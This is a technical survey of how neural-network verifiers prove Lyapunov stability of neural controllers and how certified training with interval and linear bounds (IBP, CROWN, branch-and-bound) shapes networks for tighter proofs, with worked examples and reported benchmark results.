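# Training neural controllers for tight verification bounds in Lyapunov stability proofs

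## Background: how bounds prove that a neural controller is stable

A neural controller is a neural network that steers a machine. It takes in the machine's state, such as its angles and speeds, and outputs a command for the motors. Networks can learn good control laws for machines whose physics is too complex for simple formulas. But nobody can tell from the weights whether the machine will always return to its target, and simulation tests only the starting points that engineers choose. For a drone or a vehicle, engineers would rather have a proof. The standard method, due to Aleksandr Lyapunov, uses a second function of the state that behaves like an energy. If this energy falls at every step, from every state in some region, the machine must settle at its target.

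The states can't be checked one by one because there are infinitely many of them. Programs called neural network verifiers instead check a whole box of states at once. They compute a bound, which is a number that the quantity of interest provably cannot pass anywhere in the box. The bound is conservative, often by a wide margin, and when it is too loose, the verifier has to split the box and try again on each piece. For the largest systems in this literature, the number of pieces runs into the billions.

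The number of pieces a proof needs depends on the controller and the energy function. Both are trained, so it makes sense to train them with the proof in mind. Some researchers minimise the verifier's bounds during training. Others train against searches for bad states that take little compute, and run the verifier once at the end. It isn't obvious which is better, and the answer depends on where the bounds come from and what makes them loose.

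### The condition on a box

Time runs in discrete steps. Write x(t) for the state at step t, u(x) for the controller's command in state x, and f for the physics that turns a state and a command into the next state. Controller and machine together form the closed loop:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(x(t)))

The equilibrium x* is the state that the controller should reach and hold, so f(x*, u(x*)) = x*.

The stock example is the inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor at the pivot has to swing up and balance. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, use a mass of 0.15 kg on a rod of 0.5 m. The state consists of the angle θ from upright and the angular speed ω. With a time step of 0.05 seconds and the constants multiplied out, the next state is

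θ(t+1) = θ + 0.05·ω

ω(t+1) = ω + 0.05·(19.6·sin θ − 2.67·ω + 26.7·u)

The sine term is gravity, which pulls the rod away from upright. The next term is friction, and u is the motor's torque. The region of interest, B, is the box in which θ and ω both lie between −12 and 12. This range lets θ cover nearly two full turns in each direction. The model treats θ = 2π and θ = 0 as different angles, so a rod that starts upright at θ = 2π must still rotate back a full turn to reach θ = 0.

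The Lyapunov function V is like the height of a bowl over the plane of angles and speeds, with its lowest point where the pendulum is upright and at rest. V is zero at this equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If every step of the closed loop decreases V, the pendulum ends up at the equilibrium. The states from which it does so form the region of attraction. This region is usually impossible to compute exactly, so the aim is to certify part of it, and the natural candidate is a sublevel set, which consists of all states where V is below some threshold ρ.

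Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, put the requirement in a form that a verifier can check on a box. Write x⁺ for the state that follows x. For every x in B, one of two things must hold:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, or
- V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and x⁺ lies in B.

Here κ is the fixed fraction, between 0 and 1, by which V must shrink at each step. The certified region of attraction is then S, the set of states in B with V(x) < ρ.

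If x is in S, then V(x) < ρ, so the first alternative fails and the second must hold. The next state therefore lies in B, and its V is at most (1 − κ)·V(x), which is still below ρ. So the next state is also in S, and the same argument applies at every later step. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value. With κ = 0.1, V falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps. Since V tends to zero, is continuous and is zero only at the equilibrium, and S lies inside a bounded box, the state must tend to the equilibrium.

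The proof reduces a claim about all future time to an inequality over a box of states. The inequality covers one step from every state in the box, so there is no need to follow any trajectory.

The "or V(x) ≥ ρ" clause makes it possible to certify a larger region. Earlier work, which lacked it, required V to decrease on all of B and then took the largest sublevel set that fits inside B. Yang and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the closed loop multiplies the state by 0.9, V is the squared distance from the origin, and B is the square from −1 to 1. The older method certifies the disc of radius 1, with an area of 3.14, while theirs certifies the whole square, with an area of 4. For a six-dimensional model of a quadrotor drone, a search during training could always find a violation of the older condition. That condition can hold only if all of B lies in the region of attraction,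 and there is no reason to expect this of a large box in six dimensions.

The threshold ρ must itself be found by search. Yang and colleagues start from a guess, scale it up or down until verification succeeds at one value and fails at another, and then bisect between the two. Each value tried requires a full run of the verifier.

Two parts of the problem need no checking, because the networks' design takes care of them. The controller's output is φ(x) − φ(x*) plus the command that holds the equilibrium, clipped to the motor's limits, where φ is the trained network; at x* this gives the right command whatever the weights are. For V, Yang and colleagues use one of two shapes:

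V(x) = |φ_V(x) − φ_V(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁

V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀ(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)

φ_V is another small network, R a trainable matrix, ε a small positive number, and ‖·‖₁ the sum of absolute values. Both shapes are zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere by construction. All of these networks are tiny by the standards of machine learning, with hidden layers of 8 or 16 neurons. What makes the proof hard is the size of the box, along with the tangle of controller, physics and Lyapunov function inside a single formula.

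In output feedback, the controller receives a sensor reading instead of the state. Another network, the observer, estimates the state, and the verifier treats the true state and the estimation error as one longer state. The condition stays the same, but this combined state has four dimensions for the pendulum, up from two, and eight for a simplified quadrotor with a laser range sensor.

### Interval bounds

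Most of the work of checking the condition goes into one quantity, the drop that V has to spare:

D(x) = (1 − κ)·V(x) − V(x⁺)

If a verifier can show that D is nonnegative on a box of states, V falls fast enough everywhere in that box. A certified lower bound on D is a number that D provably never goes below in the box. If the bound is zero or more, the box is verified. A negative bound alone does not show whether D falls below zero somewhere in the box or the bound is merely loose.

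The fastest way to get such a number is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper value through the formula one operation at a time. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) writes each box as a centre μ and a radius r, with one entry of r for each coordinate. An affine layer, which computes Wx + b, moves the centre to Wμ + b and changes the radius to |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. For an activation function that never decreases, such as the ReLU, max(z, 0), IBP applies the function to both ends of the interval. The whole process takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

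IBP's bounds can be loose because it keeps only a box after each operation and loses any relation between the coordinates. For example, if a square with radius 1 in each direction is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has radius 1.41. IBP applies the next 45-degree rotation to that box and gives a radius of 2, although the original square, now turned by 90 degrees, fits exactly into a box of radius 1. The same problem occurs with x − x when x is between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as independent and returns the range from −1 to 1.

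Treating V(x) and V(x⁺) as independent is especially harmful in a stability proof, because D is their difference and they rise and fall together. When V is large at x, it is nearly as large one step later. To bound D from above over a box, interval arithmetic pairs the smallest V(x) with the largest V(x⁺), though these belong to different states.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps the dependence on x. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) developed its best-known form, CROWN, for image classifiers. The method places each nonlinear operation between two straight lines. Replacing the operations with these lines reduces the formula to a single linear function of the input, whose minimum over a box is easy to find.

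Take a ReLU whose input z lies between l and h. If l ≥ 0 the ReLU just returns z, and if h ≤ 0 it returns 0, so in both cases it is already linear and the bound is exact. If the interval straddles zero, the line above the ReLU joins its two end points:

upper line: h·(z − l)/(h − l)

lower line: α·z, for any α between 0 and 1

Every such α is valid. Zhang and colleagues take α = 1 when h ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. Other operations have their own pairs of lines, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives them for sines, products and other operations that appear in equations of motion. For example, where the sine bends downwards, the lower line is the chord between its end points and the upper line is a tangent.

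With the lines in hand, CROWN works backwards from the output. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of ReLUs and the aim is a lower bound. Each ReLU with a positive weight gets replaced by its lower line. Each ReLU with a negative weight gets its upper line, because a larger value there pulls the sum down. What is left is linear in the inputs of those ReLUs, and these are in turn linear in the outputs of the layer before, so multiplying by that layer's weight matrix takes the expression one layer back. Repeating this down to the input gives

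D(x) ≥ aᵀx + b for every x in the box

with a vector a and a number b. The last step is to minimise the right-hand side. For each coordinate with a positive coefficient take the lower end of the box, and for each with a negative coefficient the upper end. In terms of centre and radius, the minimum is aᵀμ − |a|ᵀr + b.

The absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows how CROWN can give tighter bounds than IBP. Let x lie between −1 and 1. IBP bounds each ReLU between 0 and 1, so it bounds |x| between 0 and 2. CROWN's upper lines for the two ReLUs are 0.5x + 0.5 and −0.5x + 0.5. When they are added, the x terms cancel and leave 1, the true maximum. Its lower lines, x and −x, add up to 0, the true minimum.

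The same cancellation helps with D. The verifier treats the controller, the physics and both appearances of V as one formula, so the coefficients of x that come through V(x) largely cancel those that come through V(x⁺). IBP keeps only ranges, so it has no coefficients to cancel.

The lines that bound a ReLU depend on the range of its input, so that range must be computed first. Of the usual methods, running the backward procedure separately for every intermediate quantity gives the tightest ranges, but the total computation grows as m²n³ for a network of m layers with n neurons each. A common shortcut is to take the intermediate ranges from IBP and use CROWN only for the final output. Shi and colleagues do this when they compute bounds during training, when speed matters more.

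### Branch-and-bound, and the verifier as a whole

Smaller boxes give tighter bounds because a curve is closer to a straight line over a smaller range, and a ReLU is linear once its input range has shrunk enough that it no longer straddles zero. Branch-and-bound uses this by keeping a list of boxes, starting with B itself. It computes a bound for each box, removes the boxes whose bounds settle the condition, and cuts the others in half, putting the halves back on the list. The proof is complete when the list is empty.

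The only real choice in splitting a box is which side to cut. The naive rule cuts the longest side. Li and colleagues generally prefer to use the linear bound just computed and cut the dimension i with the largest |aᵢ|·(hᵢ − lᵢ), the coefficient times the length of the side. This product measures how much the bound varies along that side. Suppose a box for the pendulum is 1 radian wide in angle and 4 radians per second wide in speed, with coefficients of 10 and 1. The naive rule cuts the speed. The products are 10 for the angle and 4 for the speed, so the second rule cuts the angle. The second rule isn't always better, but a bad cut doubles the number of boxes and barely tightens the bounds.

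The verifier in most of this work, alpha-beta-CROWN, puts these parts together for the graphics processor (GPU). As Li and colleagues describe it, a typical run on a control problem goes like this:

1. It attacks. From a large batch of starting points in the box, projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the slope of the formula towards a violation, moving any point that leaves the box back inside. If it finds a violation, the property is false and the run is over.
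2. It computes one set of bounds for the whole box. On an easy problem this is enough.
3. It starts branch-and-bound, bounding tens of thousands of boxes in parallel, with further attacks on the pieces as they shrink. This goes on until no boxes are left, a violation turns up, or the time runs out.

So the possible answers are "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". Only the bounds can establish "verified", because an attack can fail to find a counterexample that exists. Gowal and colleagues show a small image classifier that classified a perturbed "eight" correctly every time under an attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, although exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same size that made it classify the image as a "two".

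Because the stability condition contains an "or", a box is verified when one alternative holds throughout it. Either the lower bound on V − ρ is nonnegative, or the bounds prove that V decreases and that the next state stays in B. A box that straddles the edge of the sublevel set can't satisfy the first alternative, so it must satisfy the second or be split. If V decreases by a positive margin at the edge, small enough boxes will pass. But as ρ approaches the largest value for which the condition holds, the margin shrinks to zero somewhere, so the last part of the certified region tends to take the most computation to verify.

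For training it is handy to fold the whole condition into one number. Shi and colleagues use

g(x) = min{ ρ − V(x), ReLU(V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)·V(x)) + (distance by which x⁺ leaves B) }

where the distance adds up the overshoot in each coordinate. The condition holds at x exactly when g(x) ≤ 0, so an upper bound on g that is zero or less settles a box. The bound comes out of ordinary arithmetic on the weights, so one can differentiate it and push it down by gradient descent, and this is what makes training on bounds possible at all.

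The Greek letters in the verifier's name stand for two refinements. Alpha is the slope of the lower line under each ReLU, which the verifier can tune by gradient descent instead of fixing it by a rule. Beta is for branching on whether a particular ReLU is on or off, information that plain bound propagation cannot use. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two inputs, x and y, each between −1 and 1. In plain bound propagation, knowing from a split elsewhere that x − y ≥ 0 does not tighten the bounds on x + y, so the method adds terms that use this constraint. For image classifiers with thousands of inputs, splitting neurons is the only practical option. For control problems, which have two to eight inputs, Yang and colleagues set the verifier to split the state space instead. Newer versions tighten the bounds in other ways, for example by using linear constraints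 to trim boxes.

Splitting the state space into smaller boxes takes rapidly more computation as dimensions are added. Halving every side of a box gives 4 pieces in two dimensions and 256 in eight. For the eight-dimensional quadrotor, Shi and colleagues report that the verifier went through 2.7 billion boxes in 0.8 hours, or close to a million a second. Even at that rate, a few more halvings of every side would produce more boxes than it could handle.

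### A system small enough to do by hand

Let the state be a single number, let the physics be x(t+1) = x(t) + u, and let the controller be u = −k·x. The closed loop is then

x(t+1) = a·x(t), with a = 1 − k

For any gain k between 0 and 1, the state shrinks towards zero. Take V = x² and, for simplicity, set κ = 0, so that any decrease in V is enough. Then D(x) = x² − a²x². A human can easily simplify this to (1 − a²)x², which is never negative. A verifier that bounds the two squares separately does not simplify the formula first, so it needs more work to reach the same conclusion.

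Consider a box from l to h, with l > 0. The true minimum of D on it is (1 − a²)l². Interval arithmetic takes the smallest x² and the largest a²x²:

interval bound: l² − a²h²

This is nonnegative only if h/l ≤ 1/a.

For the linear bound, put the tangent at the midpoint below x² and the chord between the end points above a²x²:

x² ≥ (l + h)x − (l + h)²/4

a²x² ≤ a²·((l + h)x − lh)

Subtract the second right-hand side from the first. The result slopes upwards in x, so its minimum is at x = l, and after some tidying it equals

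linear bound: (1 − a²)l² − (h − l)²/4

This is nonnegative if (h − l)²/4 ≤ (1 − a²)l².

The looseness of each method is the gap between its bound and the true minimum. For intervals, the gap is a²(h² − l²), which is a²(h + l) times the width of the box. For linear bounds, it is a quarter of the width squared. Halving the width of a small box therefore cuts the interval gap roughly in half and the linear gap to a quarter.

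On the box from 0.5 to 1 with a = 0.9, the true minimum is 0.0475. The linear bound is −0.015, and splitting the box once is enough to make it pass. The interval bound is −0.56, and bisecting until every piece passes takes 9 boxes, one of which (from 0.5625 to 0.625) has a bound of exactly zero. With a stronger controller, a = 0.7, the interval method needs 3 boxes and the linear bound passes without splitting. With a weaker one, a = 0.99, the difference in the number of boxes is much larger.

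| Closed-loop factor a | Interval boxes | Linear boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4 |

As a approaches 1, the interval count grows like 1/(1 − a), but the linear count grows only like 1/√(1 − a). Both counts are for one dimension; in six dimensions, halving every side of the boxes multiplies the number of boxes by 64.

All three controllers in the table are stable and satisfy the condition everywhere. They differ only in how much work it takes to prove this. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends partly on the controller, and a designer who is free to choose the gain can choose one that makes the proof easy. One way is to increase the slack, here (1 − a²)l², so that a loose bound is still enough. The other is to tighten the bound. In this toy system, the looseness of the linear bound doesn't depend on a, so the designer can only increase the slack.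 In a network, the weights also determine how many ReLUs straddle zero and how steep the functions are, so training can both increase the slack and tighten the bound.

Slack is not always available, though. Shi and colleagues trained the pendulum controller under two torque limits. The generous limit was 8.15 times the maximum torque gravity exerts on the rod, which occurs when the rod is horizontal, and the strict limit was 1.02 times that maximum. By the end of training under the generous limit, their method had cut the box into about 69,000 pieces, and the verifier had to check only 12 more boxes to finish. Under the strict limit, there were about 2.3 million pieces, and the verifier checked another 14,196 boxes. A weak motor presumably cannot make V fall as steeply, whatever the network outputs.

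### Trouble at the equilibrium

The example so far has avoided boxes that touch zero, because both bounds fail on them. If the box runs from 0 to h, the interval bound is −a²h² and the linear bound is −h²/4, which are both negative for every h > 0. Splitting the box in half leaves a right half that eventually passes and a left half that again starts at zero and fails in the same way, so branch-and-bound never finishes.

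Choosing better lines doesn't help either. To prove that D ≥ 0, the line below x² would have to stay on or above the line above a²x² throughout the box. Both functions are zero at x = 0, so both lines would have to pass through zero there. But a line through zero that stays below x² cannot rise, so it falls below any line through zero that stays above a²x², which has to rise. The proof fails because D and its slope are both zero at the equilibrium, so the slack and the looseness of the bounds both shrink with the square of the distance from it.

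Using V = |x| removes the difficulty, at least in one dimension. On a box from 0 to h, |x| equals x, so the linear bounds are exact. The minimum of D(x) = (1 − a)x is then 0, at the left end, and the box passes. Interval arithmetic still fails because its lower bound is 0 − ah, which is negative.

This works only if the box ends at zero. If the box runs from a negative number to a positive one, |x| has its kink inside, the upper line for |ax| lies above zero at x = 0, and the bound is negative again. When the region of interest is symmetric about the equilibrium, the first bisection cuts it at zero. Bisection never cuts a region from −1 to 2 at zero, because zero lies a third of the way along and repeated halving can't produce a cut exactly there. Yang and colleagues changed the verifier's branching rule to favour cuts at the equilibrium, reasoning that D is close to zero there and the bounds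 have to be tighter. In several dimensions this only partly solves the problem. The kinks of their first V pass through the equilibrium at an angle to the axes, so a box with its corner at the equilibrium can still have a kink running through it, no matter how small the box is.

The simplest fix is to allow a small tolerance. In the discrete-time example that Li and colleagues give for alpha-beta-CROWN, the program checks that V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)·V(x) is below 10⁻⁶ rather than at most zero. In the scalar system with a = 0.9, the linear bound on the box from 0 to h then passes once h is at most 0.002, so nine halvings of the box from 0 to 1 are enough. The tolerance makes the guarantee slightly weaker. With κ = 0.1, as in their example, the proof shows that V falls to about 10⁻⁵, which for V = x² means a distance of roughly 0.003 from the equilibrium, but it does not show that the state gets any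 closer.

Others leave the neighbourhood out. For systems in continuous time, Li and colleagues check the decrease only where V lies between two thresholds, c₁ and c₂. This proves that every trajectory starting with V below c₂ brings V below c₁ in finite time and keeps it there. Proving convergence to the equilibrium itself takes a separate argument, for instance from the linearised dynamics. Shrinking the excluded neighbourhood also takes more boxes. In the scalar system the tests depend only on the ratio h/l, so the stretch from 0.25 to 0.5 takes as many boxes as the one from 0.5 to 1. At a = 0.9, each halving of the neighbourhood adds 9 interval boxes or 2 linear ones on each side of zero.

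Wu, Clark and colleagues excluded a small cube around the origin in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023). For a six-dimensional model of a vertical take-off aircraft, they meant to check every state whose largest coordinate, ignoring signs, lies between 0.1 and 1, which leaves out a millionth of the box. Yang and colleagues found that the code tested the smallest coordinate against 0.1 instead, so it skipped every state with any coordinate within 0.1 of zero, about 47 per cent of the volume. Wu and colleagues corrected the code in December 2023. With the correct region, Yang and colleagues could no longer get the training to succeed on that system.

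## 2018 to 2024: Certified training of image classifiers, and its penalties on loose bounds

Certified training, which minimises a verifier's bounds instead of only checking them afterwards, started with image classifiers. A network that labels a photograph correctly may label it wrongly after a change to its pixels too small for a person to see, and researchers wanted proofs that no such change exists. Such a proof shows that the label stays correct for every image whose pixel values all lie within ε of the original's. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so ε = 8/255 lets each one move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

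These images form a box with one dimension for every pixel value, and a verifier can bound the network's output over it. The network scores each class and picks the highest-scoring one. The label is certified if the verifier finds a positive lower bound on the true class's lead over every other class. Certified accuracy is the share of test images whose labels are certified, and standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Most experiments use MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

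Ideally, training would minimise the worst loss in the box around each training image. Finding that worst loss exactly is as hard as verifying the network, so training needs a substitute. A PGD attack gives a lower bound on the worst loss, and a certification method gives an upper bound. Networks trained on attacks resist attacks well, but they are very hard to verify. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retrained the main methods under equal conditions, including a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network trained on attacks alone. At ε = 2/255, strong attacks failed on 72% of the test images. The verifier then spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images and certified none of them.

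### Training on interval bounds

The earliest certified training mostly used linear bounds or other elaborate bounds, and it was slow. When Gowal and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with PGD attacks and 2 minutes with the linear method then in use.

Their loss uses the range that IBP computes for each class's score. It takes the lower end of the range for the true class and the upper end for every other class. These worst-case scores, ẑ, go into the same loss function ℓ as the ordinary scores z:

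L = q·ℓ(z, y) + (1 − q)·ℓ(ẑ, y)

Here y is the true class and q is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the true class scores 3, with a range from 2 to 4, and its only rival scores 2, with a range from 1 to 3. The network labels the image correctly, but in the worst case the true class scores 2 and the rival scores 3, so the second term is large. Gradient descent can reduce it by moving the two ranges apart or by narrowing them.

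At the start of training the ranges are very wide, and training on the second term with full-size boxes often diverges. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with ε = 0, where the two terms are equal, and slowly enlarge the boxes to their final size while lowering q from 1 to ½. When they tried removing parts of the method, they found that the schedule for ε was necessary. They also found that training on larger boxes than the test requires makes the network generalise better.

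On MNIST at ε = 0.3, this raised the best certified accuracy from 80.7% to 91.95%, and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 21.8% to 32.0%. The new figures come from an exact solver, but IBP alone certified nearly as many images, 91.8% and 31.6%. Training had therefore changed these networks so that the IBP bounds, which are very loose for an ordinary network, were almost exact. The bounds were looser on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where IBP certified 44.1% and the exact solver 50.0%.

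After asking Gowal and colleagues about the CIFAR-10 result at 8/255, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) reported in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that it needed an extra loss term from PGD attacks as well as the bounds. Without that term, the exact solver certified only 27.1%.

Training with IBP greatly lowers standard accuracy. On a downscaled version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Gowal and colleagues got 51% standard accuracy with ordinary training and 16% with IBP, with a certified accuracy of 6%. Even with the better tuning of Mao and colleagues, IBP at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 reaches 48.5% standard accuracy, against 91.3% for ordinary training. Narrow ranges require strong constraints on the weights, which make the network less able to fit the images.

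Training can also make a network easier to verify with one kind of bound but not another. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with IBP on MNIST and verified it at ε = 0.3. IBP certified 89% of the images and CROWN only 35%. CROWN usually gives tighter bounds, but not for every operation. For a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 2, the interval lower bound on the output is 0, while CROWN uses the input itself as the lower bound, which can be as low as −1. A network trained with IBP can rely on the cases where interval bounds are tighter.

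### Linear bounds at the start, intervals at the end

Zhang and colleagues proposed CROWN-IBP, which uses linear bounds for the part of training where IBP is most unstable. To reduce computation, it takes the shortcut described earlier, using IBP for the ranges inside the network and CROWN only for the final output. The backward procedure then takes about N times as long as an ordinary pass, where N is the number of classes. Xu and colleagues later reformulated the loss to remove that factor.

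The loss has the same form as Gowal's, but the lower bound on the true class's lead is a weighted average of the CROWN-IBP bound and the plain IBP bound. An average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the loss is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Training begins with all the weight on the CROWN-IBP bound and shifts it to the IBP bound as the boxes grow. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues kept all the weight on the CROWN-IBP bound throughout.

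Certified accuracy rose from 44.1% to 54.0% in that setting, and from 91.8% to 93.0% on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Varying q also showed the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, when certified accuracy was 30%, standard accuracy was about 55% for CROWN-IBP and about 45% for IBP.

Zhang and colleagues abandoned the tighter bound partway through training because training on linear bounds alone seemed to restrict the network too much. When they trained a small MNIST network with an earlier linear method, the weights in its second layer stopped growing and then shrank once ε passed about 0.2, and certified accuracy fell. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing. Their explanation was a conjecture, and the search for a better one produced some of the most useful work on the subject.

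### Penalties on looseness

Other researchers penalized loose bounds directly in the loss. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) wanted to shorten the schedule of growing boxes, which had reached hundreds or thousands of passes through the data. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, they traced the need for this schedule to two faults in IBP training.

One fault is that the ranges explode from layer to layer before training begins. When an ordinary signal passes through random weights, positive and negative contributions partly cancel, so a sum of n of them grows like √n. The widths of the ranges are multiplied by the absolute values of the weights, so nothing cancels and the sum grows like n. The usual initialization keeps the signal stable and therefore multiplies the widths by about √n/4 at every layer, which is 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead draw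 the weights with a standard deviation of √(2π)/n. The average absolute value of the weights is then 2/n, and a ReLU halves the width on average, so the factor is exactly 1.

To keep the ranges from growing again, they add a tightness penalty during the warmup:

P_tight = (1/(τm)) · Σᵢ max(0, τ − Δ₀/Δᵢ)

Δ₀ is the average width of the input ranges, Δᵢ the average width at layer i, m the number of layers and τ a tolerance between 0 and 1. With τ = 0.5, a layer adds nothing to the sum as long as its ranges are at most twice as wide as the input's. If they are four times as wide, the ratio Δ₀/Δᵢ is 0.25, and the layer adds 0.25 to the sum.

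The other fault is that IBP training favours neurons that switch off. A ReLU whose input range is entirely negative outputs 0, so its output range has no width. But a network in which most neurons are dead can't classify much. The second penalty compares the neurons that are always on with those that are always off. Let a be the absolute value of the sum of the first group's range midpoints divided by the sum of the second's. The penalty for each layer is max(0, τ − min(a, 1/a)), which is zero when neither group outweighs the other by too much. A matching term compares the two groups' shares of the layer's variance in the same way.

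Both penalties fade out as the boxes reach full size, and the last phase of training uses IBP alone. Shi and colleagues also put batch normalisation after every layer, which rescales each layer's inputs to a standard mean and variance. Without this, the network can satisfy the tightness penalty just by making all its outputs small.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with 160 passes through the data, certified accuracy was 30.6% without any of these changes. Full batch normalisation raised it to 33.0%, and adding the new initial weights and the two penalties raised it to 34.4%. Standard accuracy rose with the same steps, from 42.9% to 46.2% and then 48.3%. Batch normalisation accounted for most of the gain in certified accuracy, and the new initial weights did not help by themselves. The larger gain was in training time, since the best earlier methods had needed 2,000 to 3,200 passes and 20 to 60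 times as much total computation.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022), in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, used a penalty to train networks that would benefit from branch-and-bound verification, which had become much faster by then. A network trained directly on IBP bounds gains little from a better verifier, since IBP already certifies most of what can be certified. Their method, IBP-R, instead trains on attacks and uses bounds only in the penalty.

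The penalty measures the area between the lines that enclose a ReLU. Let the neuron's input range from l to u, with l < 0 < u. The smallest convex shape around the ReLU on this range is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its base is −l and its height is u, so

area = −l·u/2

If the range doesn't contain zero, the ReLU is linear on it and the penalty is zero. The whole loss, once the warmup is over, is

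L = ℓ(attacked image) + c₁ · Σ (areas of all neurons) + c₂ · Σ |weights|

with fixed c₁ and c₂. The attacks search a box at least 1.6 times as wide as the one to be certified. An attack underestimates the worst loss, and the wider box leaves some slack for the proof.

For an example, take a neuron with two inputs x₁ and x₂, both between −1 and 1, that computes

z = 2x₁ + x₂ + 1

and then applies a ReLU. The midpoint of its range is 1 and the radius is 2 + 1 = 3, so z lies between −2 and 4. The area is 2·4/2 = 4. Now reduce the first weight from 2 to 1. The radius falls to 2, z lies between −1 and 3, and the area drops to 1.5. The largest gap between the ReLU and its upper line, which occurs at z = 0, shrinks from 1.33 to 0.75. If the first weight goes all the way to 0, the range runs from 0 to 2, the neuron is always on, and both the gap and the penalty vanish.

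The area is (r² − μ²)/2, where μ is the midpoint of the range and r is its radius. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the area by narrowing the range or by moving the midpoint further from zero. In the example, the penalty's slope is 3 with respect to each weight and −1 with respect to the constant term. One gradient step of size 0.1 changes the neuron to 1.7x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 1.1, with a range from −1.3 to 3.5 and an area of 2.3. The neuron moves towards being always on because its midpoint was already positive, whereas a neuron with a negative midpoint would move towards being always off. The area penalty therefore lacks the built-in bias towards dead neurons that Shi and colleagues had to correct.

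De Palma and colleagues compared IBP-R with COLT, an earlier method that also combines attacks with an area penalty but trains the network one layer at a time. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, IBP-R reached 62.0% certified accuracy and COLT 61.9%, both with standard accuracy of about 78%, but IBP-R took less than a third of the time to train. At ε = 8/255, IBP-R reached only 27.9% certified accuracy, while the IBP training of Shi and colleagues reached 34.4%, though with a network eight times as large.

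They also tried dropping the penalty for any image on which the attack had succeeded, reasoning that robustness cannot be proved for such an image. At 8/255 this raised standard accuracy from 51.4% to 52.7% and slightly lowered certified accuracy.

IBP-R saves time in training but loses some of it in verification. On the first 500 test images at ε = 2/255, the best version of the verifier took an average of 113 seconds per image it tried and reached the half-hour time limit on 5.7% of them. IBP's own check takes about two passes through the network. Whether the faster training is worth the slower verification depends on how many proofs one needs from the same network.

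### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that training on tighter bounds, the obvious remedy for looseness, usually gave lower certified accuracy than training on IBP bounds. They trained the same MNIST network with five kinds of bound, having first measured each bound's tightness on a fixed, ordinarily trained network as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε. IBP scored 0.73 and CROWN 3.36. After training at ε = 0.3, the IBP network had a certified accuracy of 86.8% and the CROWN network 70.2%. The other three bounds were also tighter than IBP and gave lower certified accuracy. The pattern recurred on three other image datasets, except in one case where CROWN-IBP beat IBP by 0.7 points.

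If one bound is always at least as tight as another, a perfect optimiser would do at least as well with the tighter one, because it certifies every image that the looser bound certifies on the same network. One of the five bounds, hBox, is provably tighter than IBP in this sense, yet training with it produced a worse network, with 83.7%. The fault must lie in the optimisation, and Jovanović and colleagues proposed two causes.

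The first is that some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. Take an input x between −1 and 1 and a network with a single trainable number w:

output = ReLU(x + w) + 1

For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum of the output is 1. CROWN chooses a lower line for the ReLU by comparing the two ends of the input range, w − 1 and w + 1. If w is slightly below zero, the negative end is further from zero, so CROWN uses the flat line at 0 and the bound on the output is 1. If w is slightly above zero, CROWN uses the line x + w, whose minimum is w − 1, and the bound on the output is w. As w crosses zero, the bound therefore drops from 1 to 0, although the true minimum doesn't change. The gradient doesn't reflect this jump because it only describes the slope on one side. Large networks have many such neurons, and their jumps add up, whereas IBP's bounds never jump.

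The second cause is sensitivity, the paper's term for how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. When the first layer's weights move a distance δ in a fixed direction, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in δ, because IBP only adds ranges and cuts them off at zero. CROWN's upper line has the slope u/(u − l), which puts δ into a denominator, and the next layer adds up many such fractions with different denominators. For a network with three weight layers and M neurons in each, the result is a ratio of polynomials with degree up to 6M², or 60,000 when M = 100. Such functions can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck. The degree is an upper limit, and an actual network may behave much better.

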